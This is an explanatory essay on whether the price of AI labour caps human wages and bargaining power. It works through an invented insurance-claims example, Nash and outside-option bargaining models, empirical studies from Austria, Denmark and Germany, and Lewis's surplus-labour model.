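# Human bargaining power when AI sets the outside option for labour

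## The question and the argument in six steps

Bargaining power in a labour market is the ability of workers or employers to move the terms of a job in their favour. It depends heavily on each side's outside option, the best alternative it has if it leaves the deal permanently. For most of industrial history, an employer's main outside option was to hire someone else. Artificial intelligence adds a new one, because employers can now buy from software companies some of the work they would otherwise pay people to do. Economists disagree about how far this will lower pay or weaken workers. Part of the question is what happens when employers have the AI option but never use it.

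In an invented example, Ana handles claims for an insurance company and earns $30 an hour. When the company set that rate, her work was worth $40 an hour to it. Better software has since raised that to $60, so she asks for $45. Her manager has a quote from a vendor whose AI system would do the same claims for $35 an hour, including computing, checking and the cost of mistakes. At any wage above $35, the company would do better to sign with the vendor. Ana knows this, so they settle on $34 and the company never buys the system.

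The quote decided the outcome even though nobody lost a job, no AI did any work, and Ana's pay rose by 13 per cent. Without the quote, the company could have paid her $45 an hour and still come out $15 an hour ahead. A survey of AI use would not detect this effect, because the insurer didn't use any AI.

Real negotiations rarely provide such clear evidence. The financial news service 9fin reported that the largest clients of Wall Street law firms have begun asking for lower fees because of the time AI should save. These requests are at an early stage and concern fees between businesses, not wages. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes a case in which the buyer did use the machine. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, said that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it began sending translators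 machine drafts to correct. Correcting a draft should take less time than translating from scratch, so we cannot infer from the 70 per cent cut in the rate how far hourly pay fell.

### Four terms

Marginal product is the extra output from one more worker or one more hour. If four handlers clear 100 claims a day and five clear 115, the fifth handler's marginal product is 15 claims, although the average across all five is 23. A firm gains by hiring as long as the next person adds more than she costs, which is why textbook models tie pay to marginal product. Official productivity statistics measure average output per worker, which can rise for years while marginal product stays the same. If an AI system could do the fifth handler's claims, the most she is worth to the company is the price of that system, because that is what hiring her saves.

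Supply is elastic when it can grow a great deal with little or no rise in price. Economists measure elasticity by dividing the percentage change in the quantity supplied by the percentage change in price. If 10 per cent more pay brings in 5 per cent more nurses, the elasticity is 0.5, and a hospital that wants many more nurses must pay a lot more. If the elasticity were 50, the hospital could hire many more nurses at close to the current wage. In the extreme case, which the economist W. Arthur Lewis called "unlimited" supply, employers can hire as many people as they want at the current wage.

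The labour share is the part of total income paid to workers. The official US definition for a sector of the economy, given in FRED's *Business Sector* series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, is the sector's labour compensation divided by the value of its output in current dollars. This equals hourly pay divided by the value of output per hour, so the share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than that value, even if pay is growing.

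Monopsony power is an employer's power to pay less than a worker's marginal product because the worker cannot easily change jobs. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that cut pay by one cent would lose its whole staff. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* explains that actual workers often stay because finding and moving to another job takes time and money. Economists can therefore gauge monopsony power by how weakly quitting responds to pay. AI may affect this power too, since Ana has fewer good offers to leave for if every insurer in town has the same vendor's quote.

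### The argument

The worry that AI will act as a reserve of labour rests on six claims.

1. Pay depends partly on what each side gets without the other. A worker with a good offer elsewhere can hold out for more, and an employer with a cheap substitute can hold out for less.
2. A large reserve of labour at a fixed price holds pay down while productivity rises. An employer who can always hire one more person at the same wage has little need to share the gains with the people already there.
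3. AI labour, meaning work that AI systems do in place of paid human hours, is becoming such a reserve. Once a system can do a task, its owner can run more copies for roughly the cost of the computing.
4. The AI price of a task, meaning the full cost of having AI do it to the required standard, then caps what people can earn for it. The cap holds even in jobs that AI does not take, as it did for Ana.
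5. Workers gained political voice, the ability to shape what government does by voting, organising, striking or protesting, partly because others needed their labour.
6. That voice therefore weakens as the need for their labour shrinks. A farm reserve runs out when the spare farmhands have found other work, while an AI reserve grows with the supply of computers and need never run out.

Much of the dispute about pay is over which workers the cap applies to. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026) models two groups, workers whom AI can replace and workers who complement it. As firms adopt more AI, pay falls for the replaceable group. It rises throughout for the complementary group, because firms need these people both to use AI in making final goods and to build the AI itself. The fourth claim therefore applies to one part of the workforce, and its importance depends on how large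 that part is and whether people can leave it. A worker can also belong to both groups. For example, software made Ana more productive, and other software could have replaced her.

The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a US think tank, argues instead that unbalanced power in the labour market makes any technology, including AI, threatening to workers, and that the best AI policy for them is to strengthen their bargaining position. Ana's case partly supports this objection. The vendor's quote capped her pay at $35 but did not determine how far below that she would settle, and a worker with no other offers might have got only $30. A union contract that barred the insurer from replacing handlers would have removed the cap. But a union without such a clause faces the same quote Ana did, and every extra dollar it wins brings the insurer closer to switching to the vendor.

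The two political claims need separate evidence. Citizens keep the vote whether or not any employer needs them, so someone can accept the cap on pay and still reject the conclusion about voice. Political voice could also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI or wages.

### Where the analogy comes from

The idea that a reserve of labour can hold pay down while firms grow rich is older than AI. Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, applied it to crowded, poor economies such as those of Egypt, India and Jamaica. He divided them into a subsistence sector of family farming and petty trade, and a capitalist sector of firms that hire for profit. Firms could hire from the subsistence sector at a steady wage, so nearly all the benefit of better techniques went to profits until the surplus labour ran out. Economists now call that moment the Lewis turning point.

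Lewis traced the reserve of labour to farmers, casual workers, petty traders, servants, women working at home, and population growth. He rejected another source that Karl Marx had proposed, workers made redundant by machinery, "on empirical grounds", writing that the accumulation of capital had plainly shrunk the reserve in the past. An argument that puts machines in the place of farmhands therefore uses Lewis's model with the source of labour he rejected.

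Lukas Schlogl and Andy Sumner (2018) took that step knowingly in *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army*, which is about developing countries. They split the economy into an automation-prone sector, whose jobs are easy to automate, and an automation-resistant sector, whose jobs are hard to automate. Automation, they wrote, creates "unlimited supplies of artificial labor" in the automation-prone sector. They added that "the sheer capacity alone to build and deploy robots" arguably limits the pay and bargaining power of workers there, so robots could hold down wages even where employers haven't installed them. The word "arguably" is theirs, and they based the claim on their framework, not on wage data.

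They called the result "Lewis 2.0", a mixture of Lewis and Marx. Workers in this model leave their jobs because machines undercut them, not for better pay as Lewis's farm workers did. Once automated production costs less than the lowest wage a worker will accept, surplus workers crowd into automation-resistant jobs and push pay down there too. Schlogl and Sumner therefore expected stagnant wages rather than mass unemployment in the short to medium term, and warned that this could strain the social contract. They saw no turning point, because the supply of artificial labour does not depend on how many people are born.

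Schlogl and Sumner thought that firms do not automate everything they can. In Indonesia an electronic payment system put some 20,000 toll-booth jobs at risk, but in early 2018 there were still no reports of mass lay-offs. The state-owned operator, Jasa Marga, said it would move the toll keepers to other positions and keep them as permanent staff. Schlogl and Sumner suggested that the business might have been expanding, that sacking so many people might have been politically difficult, or that it might simply have been too early for lay-offs. These explanations have different implications for bargaining. If politics prevents a company from dismissing workers, its threat to replace them is much weaker, however good its machines are.

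Later work has examined how far crowding depends on the technology. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) models an economy that imports its AI and has about half its workforce in informal jobs, as in much of Latin America. In the model, cheaper AI weakens demand for formal workers and sends them into informal work only if AI substitutes for formal labour. If AI complements formal labour, the formal sector expands.

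*Against the Lewis Model* (2026), an essay in the online political economy magazine *Phenomenal World*, makes a harsher criticism, that Lewis himself had the history backwards. It argues that scarce labour in the rich countries was a temporary feature of the decades after 1945, and that firms keep recreating a surplus by replacing workers with machines whenever wages press on profits. The essay points out that the average wage of US production workers almost doubled between 1948 and 1979, then rose only 11 per cent over the next four decades. If that reading is right, the contrast in the sixth claim is too sharp, because the older kind of reserve never ran out permanently either. The wage figures alone cannot establish it, because weaker unions and foreign competition would produce the same slowdown, and the essay itself gives strong unions part of the credit for the earlier wage growth.

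### Pay, labour share and leverage

In most arguments about AI and work, people conflate three quantities. The level of pay is what a worker earns, usually per hour and after inflation. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers. Worker leverage is workers' ability to get better terms by refusing to work or threatening to, alone or together. Ana's settlement moved these quantities in different directions, assuming that prices have not changed and that an experienced handler takes months to replace.

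| | Before her request | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour's claims | $40 | $60 |
| Hourly pay | $30 | $34 |
| Her share of that value | 75% | 57% |
| Company's loss per hour if she leaves | $10 | $1 |

Before, if she left, the company would lose $40 of claims an hour and save her $30 wage, a net loss of $10 an hour until it found a replacement. Now the vendor's system would replace her at $35 an hour, one dollar more than she costs. Her pay has risen, but her leaving would cost the company $1 an hour instead of $10. If the vendor later drops its price to $28, she will have almost no bargaining power.

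Pay and the labour share can also move in opposite directions across a whole economy. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the conditions for this in a formal model. They depend on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other when relative prices change. More AI lowers the labour share whenever that elasticity is above 1. The threshold for wages is different, so in some cases more AI raises the real wage while lowering the labour share.

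Recent US figures show a similar pattern. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent while labour cost per unit of output fell by 0.7 per cent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), which implies that hourly pay rose by about 2.9 per cent before inflation. The labour share had already reached a record low in the previous quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). According to the news site GDN Online, the series began in 1947 and the share has been falling for decades, through the decline of unions and the movement of well-paid work abroad. AI therefore cannot have caused most of the fall.

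Bargaining power has no such headline figure, so economists infer it from how people move between jobs. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared more and less exposed occupations in US knowledge industries before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that median hourly pay in a heavily exposed occupation (the 90th percentile) fell 4.9 per cent relative to a lightly exposed one (the 10th), with no detectable change in employment. Direct moves from one job to another fell by more than a quarter, and quitting became less sensitive to pay, which suggests that employers had gained monopsony power. Employment figures alone would not have shown these changes. The exposure index measures the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses one, so the estimates mix employers like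 Ana's with agencies like Čermoch's.

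## How outside options divide the gains from a job

Economists have two standard ways of predicting where a deal like Ana's falls between the two sides' limits. Under one, a cheap AI system lowers the pay of everyone it could replace. Under the other, it affects only people who would otherwise earn more than the system costs.

Both start from the surplus from a job, which is what the worker and employer together gain beyond what they could get elsewhere. Let *y* be the value of the worker's output, *b* her outside option, and *v* the profit the employer could make without her. She will not work for less than *b*, and the employer will not pay more than *y* − *v*. The surplus is the difference between those limits, *y* − *b* − *v*.

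### The Nash wage

The most common wage formula in labour economics comes from the mathematician John Nash. It picks the wage *w* that makes the weighted product of the two sides' gains as large as possible:

(*w* − *b*)^*s* × (*y* − *v* − *w*)^(1 − *s*)

The weight *s* is the bargaining share, the fraction of the surplus that goes to the worker. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives *s*/(*w* − *b*) = (1 − *s*)/(*y* − *v* − *w*), so the two gains stand in the ratio of the two weights. Solving for the wage gives

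*w* = *b* + *s*(*y* − *b* − *v*)

The worker receives her outside option plus her share of the surplus. Suppose her output is worth 100 a day, her outside option is 20 and her share is one half. If the employer has no alternative to her, *v* is 0, the surplus is 80 and the wage is 60. If an AI system can do the job equally well for 50, the employer could make 50 without her, so *v* is 50, the surplus shrinks to 30 and the wage falls to 35. If the AI costs 70, *v* is 30, the surplus is 50 and the wage is 45. She loses a quarter of her pay in this last case, even though she was already cheaper than the AI at 60.

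When AI can do the whole job, *v* equals output minus the AI price, *c*, so the formula reduces to *w* = (1 − *s*)*b* + *sc*, which doesn't depend on output. Suppose better tools double the value of a day's work to 200 and the AI can still do that work for 50. The wage stays at 35, whereas without the AI it would have risen from 60 to 110.

The half share is a convention, and the evidence points to a lower figure. Mengano (2025), in *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power*, estimated the worker's share from how closely pay follows productivity in listed US firms and in French payroll records, and found an average of 17 per cent in the United States and 25 per cent in France. The US figure peaked above 30 per cent in the 1980s and fell to 15 per cent in the 2010s. Technology seems to have contributed little to this decline. With a share of 17 per cent, the worker in the example earns 33.6 without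 AI, 28.5 when AI costs 70 and 25.1 when it costs 50. Each one-dollar fall in the price of AI lowers her pay by 17 cents instead of 50, because she was getting less of the surplus to begin with.

### Outside options that only set a limit

Bargaining theorists in the 1980s questioned whether an employer could really use a quote of 70 to push down a wage of 60. They modelled the talks as a sequence of offers, in which one side proposes a wage and the other can accept it, make a counter-offer, or leave for good. Suppose the worker lives on 20 a day during the talks and the employer earns nothing. Each day of delay then wastes 80. If the two are equally patient, they immediately agree to split that 80 evenly, which gives a wage of 60.

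Now the employer gets the quote of 70 for the AI. It makes 40 a day from the worker at a wage of 60, and with the AI it would make 30. If she refuses to go below 60, the employer would lose 10 a day by leaving, so its threat to leave is not credible and the wage stays at 60. If the quote were 50, the employer would make 50 a day with the AI, so it would leave unless she came down to 50. She does, because 50 is still far better than the 20 she would get without the job. She need not go any lower, because at 50 the employer gains nothing by leaving.

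| AI price | Employer's profit without the worker | Nash wage | Wage if outside options only set a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 25 | 30 |

Economists call this the outside option principle: an outside option matters only if taking it beats the deal on the table. Under this principle the price of AI only caps the wage, whereas under the Nash formula any fall in that price lowers the wage. Ana's $34 is one dollar under the quote, so it is consistent with a cap. An even split under the Nash formula would give her $34 only if her own outside option were worth $33.

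*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions, and the principle did well compared with the conventional formula. The experiment tested the logic of bargaining and did not involve real jobs, where people may not know each other's alternatives.

The principle also depends on how the bargainers form their expectations. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, studied a seller with two possible buyers, one who values the good at *h* and one who values it at a lower amount, *l*. The principle predicts a price equal to the larger of *h*/2 and *l*. Similarly, a worker worth 100 to one employer would get 70 if she is worth 70 to another, and 50 if she is worth 40 to the other. This prediction holds if each party's strategy depends only on the current state of the talks. If strategies can also depend on what happened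 earlier, the seller can get any price from *h*/2 to *h*.

An outside offer can also raise a worker's wage above the amount offered. Chen, Ko and Li (2018), in *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation*, modelled a worker who already has a contract and then receives a better offer. If she expects her employer merely to match that offer tomorrow, she loses nothing by leaving today, so her threat to leave is credible and she can demand the entire surplus. In the model, any wage between the offer and the entire surplus is possible, and in some outcomes she leaves.

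In their model, Chen and colleagues gave the outside offer to the worker, but they also pointed to employers with outside options of their own. Volvo Trucks won much lower wages from the United Auto Workers by raising the possibility of moving work from Virginia to Mexico. Halliburton did move from Maryland to Mexico after workers rejected its offers. If an AI quote worked in the same way, an employer might push pay well below the quote, though their model does not show this.

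### What each side earns while talks drag on

The two approaches differ in what they assume each side falls back on. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses two reasons to settle, impatience and the fear that talks will collapse. Both lead to Nash's solution if the right fallback is used. For impatient bargainers, the fallback is disagreement income, which is what each side receives while talks continue and neither has left. For bargainers who fear a collapse, it is what each would get afterwards. The figures 60, 45 and 35 come from using outside options as the fallback, while 60, 60 and 50 come from using disagreement income and treating outside options as limits.

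The second set of numbers holds only if the worker's 20 is disagreement income, which she receives during talks, perhaps from savings, family support or part-time earnings. If she could get the 20 only by giving up on the job, both sides would earn nothing during talks. They would then split the whole 100 equally, and her wage would be 50 with or without an AI system costing 70.

Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, applied this reasoning to hiring. Once an employer has found a suitable applicant, both would lose by starting again with someone else, so neither can credibly threaten to do so, but they can threaten to delay agreement. Their example is General Motors and the United Auto Workers. The union builds up a strike fund, the company builds up stocks of cars, and each watches what a stoppage costs the other. Except in extreme circumstances,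 the workers do not consider resigning for good and the company does not consider replacing them all. Hall and Milgrom concluded that a law making it costlier for GM to discharge strikers would not affect the wage.

AI can be either an outside option or a source of disagreement income. If an insurer must spend months installing a system and cannot easily go back, the system is an outside option that caps pay. If the insurer can switch a system on for the length of the dispute and cancel it afterwards, the system is more like GM's stock of cars, and the profit from it counts as disagreement income. If the AI costs 70, the employer makes 30 a day while it waits, and pay under an even split falls from 60 to 45, which is the Nash figure.

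AI can lower a worker's pay in this way even if she is right that it cannot do her job. If the system kept enough work going to earn the employer 10 a day during talks, the wage would fall to 55.

The chance that talks will collapse also makes AI more of a drag on wages. Hall and Milgrom's model includes a 0.55 per cent chance each day that the job opportunity will disappear during bargaining. This chance matters little when outside conditions will soon change anyway, so a passing recession moves wages less in their model than the Nash formula predicts. But because the daily chance of collapse is nearly thirty times the daily interest rate, an outside option that shifts permanently keeps about 97 per cent of its Nash weight in their wage equation.

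AI will probably stay cheap. If the employer would buy it when wage talks collapsed, the wage with AI priced at 70 would be nearer to 45 than to 60. The crucial 0.55 per cent rate of collapse is uncertain, because Hall and Milgrom chose it to match swings in US unemployment and did not observe it in actual negotiations.

Their figures also suggest that the invented example sets the limits too far apart. They measured pay over the whole life of a job in days of output. In their model of the US labour market, the applicant would accept as little as 616 days' worth, the employer would pay up to 636, and the two agree on 627. On those numbers, an AI system that did the job for 2 per cent less than the value of its output would undercut the wage. The cap could therefore fall to the level of ordinary pay long before AI became much cheaper than people.

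### Two meanings of "AI sets the outside option"

When AI sets the outside option for labour, that option may be the employer's or the worker's. The employer may be able to use AI in place of this worker, which raises *v*. Or AI may lower what every other employer would pay her, which reduces *b*. In Ana's case, the vendor's quote raised *v*, and *b* would fall if every other insurer in town had the same quote.

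In the Nash formula, a one-dollar fall in the AI price lowers the wage by *s*, and a one-dollar fall in the worker's outside option lowers it by 1 − *s*. With an even split, the two effects are equal. With Mengano's US share of 17 per cent, the wage falls by 17 cents in the first case and 83 cents in the second. So if workers get little of the surplus, AI's effect on the rest of the labour market matters far more to them than whether it can do their own job.

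Under the outside option principle, an offer from another employer affects a worker's pay only if it exceeds what she would otherwise settle for. Suppose a worker whose output is worth 100 would settle for 60, but a competitor offers her 80. Her employer matches the offer. If AI cuts the competitor's offer to 70, her pay falls to 70. Once the offer drops below 60, further cuts to it no longer reduce her pay. People who have used outside offers to raise their pay therefore lose most when AI lowers those offers, while people who never had such offers may notice no change.

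A worker can suffer from a weaker outside option even if AI cannot do any part of her job, as long as it can do the jobs she would otherwise have moved to. The effect is therefore hard to see in measures of AI exposure that cover only a worker's own tasks.

### Unemployment benefits and pay in Austria

No study has measured how wages respond to a known AI quote, but economists have tested the theory on workers' alternatives. The cleanest test concerns unemployment benefits. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) examines four Austrian reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, that raised benefits for people in some pay ranges but not in others. The 1985 reform raised benefits by as much as 28 per cent. The paper compares wage growth in the two groups, using social security records for about 1.75 million employed workers. Austria suits the question because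 people who quit can also claim benefits, after 28 days.

The Nash formula predicts that wages respond clearly to benefits. Jäger and colleagues set the bargaining share at 10 per cent, the average in studies of how firms' gains reach wages, and estimated that a worker who leaves a job spends about a tenth of the following years on benefits. An extra dollar of benefits should then add about 9 cents to her wage directly. It should also raise the pay she could expect in her next job, which improves her bargaining position in this one and adds another 39 cents. The predicted total is 48 cents, or 24 cents after allowing for time out of work without benefits.

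In the data, wages rose by less than one cent per dollar, and the preferred estimates rule out a rise of more than about three cents. Even with a bargaining share of one half, the formula predicts nine cents, which is above that range.

Slow pay adjustment does not explain the result, because the researchers found no effect after two years, or among people hired straight out of unemployment, whose wages are set afresh. The effect was also no larger for workers who were likely to be unemployed for long. Collective agreements do not explain it either. They cover about 95 per cent of Austrian workers, but they set minimum rates, and average pay in manufacturing was more than 20 per cent above them.

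This result casts doubt on the simple Nash wage, and so weakens the case that an AI system costing 70 would lower a wage from 60 to 45, since that figure comes from the same formula. It is weaker evidence about how the employer's outside option affects wages. The full formula includes a term for what the employer could get without the worker, but Jäger and colleagues left it out because they compared workers in the same labour markets. That comparison also removes the effect of anything that changes the whole market at once, as cheap AI might.

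What the Austrian result implies for AI depends on why wages failed to respond:

- If outside options only set limits, few people would prefer benefits to their job, so raising benefits changes nothing. Benefits replaced 41 per cent of earnings at the start of the period and 55 per cent of after-tax earnings by 2001. An AI system that costs less than the worker does beat the deal on the table, so it would still cap her pay.
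- If disagreement income decides the split, AI matters to the extent that employers can use it during talks. This explanation fits employed workers better than new hires, because an unemployed applicant goes on drawing benefits while she negotiates.
- If workers receive nearly all the surplus, the Nash formula does fit the Austrian data. But then *s* is close to 1, and the wage follows the AI price almost dollar for dollar. Jäger and colleagues rejected this reading because firms share so little of their gains with workers.
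- If employers post a wage and do not negotiate at all, benefits can still influence the wage they choose. A cheaper AI system could lead them to post lower wages or fewer jobs.

The Austrian calculation also shows how the two meanings of the phrase differ. If the same formula is applied to AI, with the same 10 per cent share, a one-dollar fall in the AI price at a single employer lowers the wage there by 10 cents. If the price falls by a dollar at every employer, the worker's next job pays less too, and the wage falls by about 52 cents, assuming that jobs are as easy to find as before. The Austrian researchers found no sign of the feedback that produces the extra 42 cents, but they tested it using benefits, which most employed people never expect to need.

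### News and beliefs about other jobs

Offers from other employers seem to affect pay, though not for everyone. In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon (2019) had to separate the effect of better outside options from that of greater productivity, since whatever makes a worker attractive to other employers usually makes her more valuable to her current one. They used the fact that people hear about jobs from former coworkers. With monthly Danish pay records for 2008 to 2016, they tracked hiring at the firms where each worker's former colleagues now worked. Two people in the same occupation at the same firm could therefore hear about different jobs.

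Ten more openings at those firms raised a worker's chance of changing jobs that month by 15 per cent, from a base of about 1 per cent, and raised her earnings over the year by about $50. The average gain is small because most people did not renegotiate. If all the gain had gone to those who renegotiated, their base pay would have risen by 11 per cent. People who stayed in their jobs gained about a fifth as much as people who moved. That ratio would be zero if employers never responded to outside offers, and one if pay followed the market price of a worker's skills.

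The gains were concentrated among skilled workers, with an effect for professionals double that for technicians and nearly five times that for the least skilled group. Caldwell and Harmon also estimated that wage growth would fall significantly if employed people received job offers half as often, which is one way that AI could weaken workers' alternatives. Skilled workers would lose largely because they could bargain less in their current jobs, and less skilled workers mostly because they would change jobs less often.

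People with two jobs provide a similar test, because a raise in the second job improves their alternative to the first. *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?* reports that such raises lifted pay in the main job only slightly on average, and mainly for the top quarter of earners. Workers in the bottom quarter got no significant increase and became more likely to leave. They mostly use an outside option to leave rather than to bargain. If AI removed their other jobs, they would lose that way to leave, but their current wage might not change at first.

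Other evidence suggests that the number of offers matters more than the cost of unemployment. Sadhika Bagga points to earlier research showing that US wages track the rate at which employed people find new jobs much more closely than the rate at which unemployed people find work. In Germany, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026) surveyed 772 firms for *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* and found that most were willing to bargain with individuals. Among nearly 10,000 full-time workers, most of those who received an outside offer turned it down and stayed. Pay data would show no job change for these workers, even if the offer had won them a raise.

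Bargaining also depends on what workers believe about their outside options. Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to leave for another employer. They compared the answers with administrative records of what happened to coworkers who had lost their jobs. Where the records implied a 10 per cent change, workers expected about 1 per cent. Most assumed that other employers paid roughly what theirs did. Workers at low-paying firms were too pessimistic. Those at firms around the 25th percentile of pay underestimated the change by about 10 percentage points.

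In a 2022 online experiment with 2,468 people, the same researchers showed a random half of them the average pay of similar workers. Those who saw it corrected much of their earlier error about pay elsewhere. For every 10 percentage points that people raised their estimate of pay elsewhere, their stated probability of quitting rose by 2.6 percentage points. The researchers measured intentions at the end of the survey, so the experiment does not show whether anyone quit or got a raise.

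Workers may know more about particular employers than these averages suggest. In *Firm Pay and Worker Search*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2024) asked German workers what specific firms would pay them, and the answers closely tracked those firms' actual pay policies. But a worker can have a fair idea of what a nearby company pays and still be wrong about the job she would end up with.

These errors could delay the effect of AI on bargaining or bring it forward. If AI lowered pay at other firms by 10 per cent and workers adjusted as little as the German respondents did, they would go on asking for raises almost as before. Their employers, who see more applicants and quotes than workers do, might have a more accurate view. Workers could also overestimate what AI can do. A quote for a system that does not work would still hold down the pay of someone who believed it did.

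## Surplus labour and the fixed wage in the Lewis model

In the bargaining models, the economist chooses the value of a worker's outside option. Lewis wanted to explain what determines it in a poor, crowded country, and why it might stay low for decades while firms grew richer.

### Why the farm sets the factory wage

Suppose five adults work a small plot that yields 100 units of food a year, and each eats 20. Four of them could bring in the same harvest if they worked harder, so the fifth adult's marginal product is zero. She still eats 20, because families share what they grow and do not pay members for what each one adds. She will not take a factory job that pays less than 20. Her outside option is therefore the farm's average product, which can be far above her marginal product.

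Many farmers rented their land, and Lewis expected landlords to raise rents until tenants kept only a minimum set by custom. This made little difference to his argument, because firms could still hire as many people as they wanted at about the same low wage. Custom also kept many townspeople in work that added little to output. In Barbados 16 per cent of the population worked in domestic service, and employers in poor countries felt bound to keep messengers they hardly needed.

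Lewis reported that capitalist firms usually paid at least 30 per cent more than people could earn in subsistence work. If subsistence income is 20, a 30 per cent margin makes the capitalist wage 26. Part of the gap only covered higher rents and transport costs in towns. Lewis suggested that the rest might compensate people for giving up an easier-going life, or reflect that experienced workers were more useful. Factory workers might also get used to a higher standard of living and defend it, sometimes through trade unions.

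A profit-seeking firm hires until the next worker's marginal product falls to the wage. When it reinvests its profits in buildings and machines, the marginal product rises again. Where labour is scarce, firms would then outbid each other for workers and pay would go up. In Lewis's model labour is in surplus, so firms hire more people at the fixed wage of 26 until the marginal product is back down to 26. Lewis meant this to apply only to unskilled work. He thought shortages of skilled workers would be temporary because firms or governments would train more of them.

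### A worked example

Suppose the country has 740 working people. In the capitalist sector, the marginal product of labour is 100 − *L*/*K*, where *L* is the number of workers and *K* the number of units of capital. Firms hire until this equals the wage of 26, so each unit of capital creates 74 jobs (*L* = 74*K*). Total output is the sum of the workers' marginal products, 100*L* − *L*²/(2*K*). That comes to 63 per worker, of which 26 goes to the worker and 37 to the owner.

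| Units of capital | Workers in the capitalist sector | Wage | Total wages in the sector | Profits | Profits as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 26 | 3,848 | 5,476 | 26% |
| 5 | 370 | 26 | 9,620 | 13,690 | 45% |
| 10 | 740 | 26 | 19,240 | 27,380 | 59% |
| 12 | 740 | 38 | 28,367 | 22,817 | 45% |

National income here includes 20 for each person still in the subsistence sector. As capital grows from 2 units to 10, profits rise fivefold and the wage stays at 26. Workers gain only because more of them earn 26 instead of 20. The labour share within the capitalist sector stays at 41 per cent. Profits grow as a share of national income because people are moving out of the subsistence sector, which earns no profit.

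At 10 units of capital, everyone has a job in the capitalist sector. Owners who add two more units must compete for the same 740 people, and the wage jumps to about 38. Output rises by 10 per cent, but profits fall by 17 per cent.

The gains from technical progress also go entirely to profits while the reserve lasts. Suppose there are 5 units of capital and an invention doubles the marginal product at every level of employment. If the number of workers were fixed at 370, the wage would double to 52. Because firms can draw on the reserve, they instead hire another 65 people, which brings the marginal product back to 26. Output per worker rises from 63 to 113 and profits rise from 13,690 to 37,845, while the wage stays at 26.

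Lewis designed the model to explain how a country that saves 4 or 5 per cent of its income comes to save 12 to 15 per cent. He reasoned that profits had to grow faster than other income, since nearly all saving came from profits. In the example, each unit of capital earns 2,738 for as long as the reserve of labour lasts, so owners have no reason to stop investing.

The gains can go to buyers instead of owners. Lewis's example was sugar, where output per acre had roughly trebled in 75 years while the workers still went barefoot and lived in shacks. Tropical food farming was so unproductive that plantations could hire all the workers they wanted at a very low wage, and competition passed the benefit of better methods to foreign buyers through cheaper sugar. On this reasoning, better methods in food farming would have helped sugar workers more than better methods in sugar did.

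### What ends the process

The reserve runs out when capital has grown enough to employ everyone. Lewis thought this was achievable even with a growing population. If it takes an investment of 3 per cent of national income to create jobs for 1 per cent more people, a country that invests 12 per cent can keep up with population growth of 4 per cent a year. Western Europe's population grew by only about 1 per cent a year while it industrialised.

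Pay could also rise enough to stop investment while there was still surplus labour. Lewis gave four ways in which this might happen:

- People leave the farms, and those who stay share the food among fewer. If one of the five adults leaves and the harvest stays at 100, the others eat 25 each, and the next to leave will ask for more.
- The growing industrial workforce needs more food. Its price rises, so firms must pay workers a larger part of what they produce.
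- Farmers adopt better seeds, fertilisers or methods, which raises what people can earn without a factory job.
- Factory workers come to expect a better life, and trade unions or employers' consciences help them get it.

Owners therefore have an interest in keeping subsistence farmers poor. Lewis wrote that Japanese farm productivity doubled between 1880 and 1910, but that landlords and the state took much of the gain through higher rents and taxes, which also held down wages in industry.

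Ranis and Fei (1961), in *A Theory of Economic Development*, thought Lewis had neglected farming, and they worked out the food problem in detail. They assumed that custom keeps the farm wage at the average product of farm labour when development begins. They also distinguished redundant workers, who add nothing to the harvest, from a larger group of "disguisedly unemployed" workers, who add less than they eat.

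Imagine a village of 100 people who harvest 2,000 units of food and eat 20 each. Suppose 30 of them are redundant, about the highest proportion that Ranis and Fei thought likely in densely populated parts of Asia. Their formulas then divide the movement off the land into three phases.

1. The first 30 people leave, and the harvest stays at 2,000. The 70 who remain eat 1,400, and the other 600 units feed the migrants at 20 each.
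2. The next 25 or so leave. Each of them had added something to the harvest, though less than 20. By the time 50 people have gone, the harvest is about 1,840 and there are only 16.7 units for each migrant. Food becomes dearer, and firms have to pay more of their own products for the same work.
3. After that, each remaining farm worker adds more than 20. Landlords now gain by competing for workers, so market forces replace custom in setting the farm wage, and factories have to match it.

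Ranis and Fei called the start of the second phase the shortage point and the start of the third the commercialisation point. They placed the Lewis turning point at the shortage point. Industrial pay therefore starts to rise while many farm workers still add less to output than they eat.

Better farming moves the two points towards each other. If harvests rose by 11 per cent at every level of employment, the village would produce enough food to give everyone 20 units until 52 people had left, which is also when landlords would start to compete for workers. Growth in farm productivity therefore lets industry expand for longer at a steady wage, but makes farm pay rise sooner.

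Population growth delays the turning point by adding to the reserve of surplus labour. Ranis and Fei calculated that if 30 per cent of farm workers are redundant and the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, industrial employment must grow by about 5 per cent a year for the economy to reach the turning point in 20 years. With population growth of 1 per cent, the required rate falls to about 3 per cent. The economy never reaches the turning point if industrial employment never grows faster than the population.

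### Immigration and the export of capital

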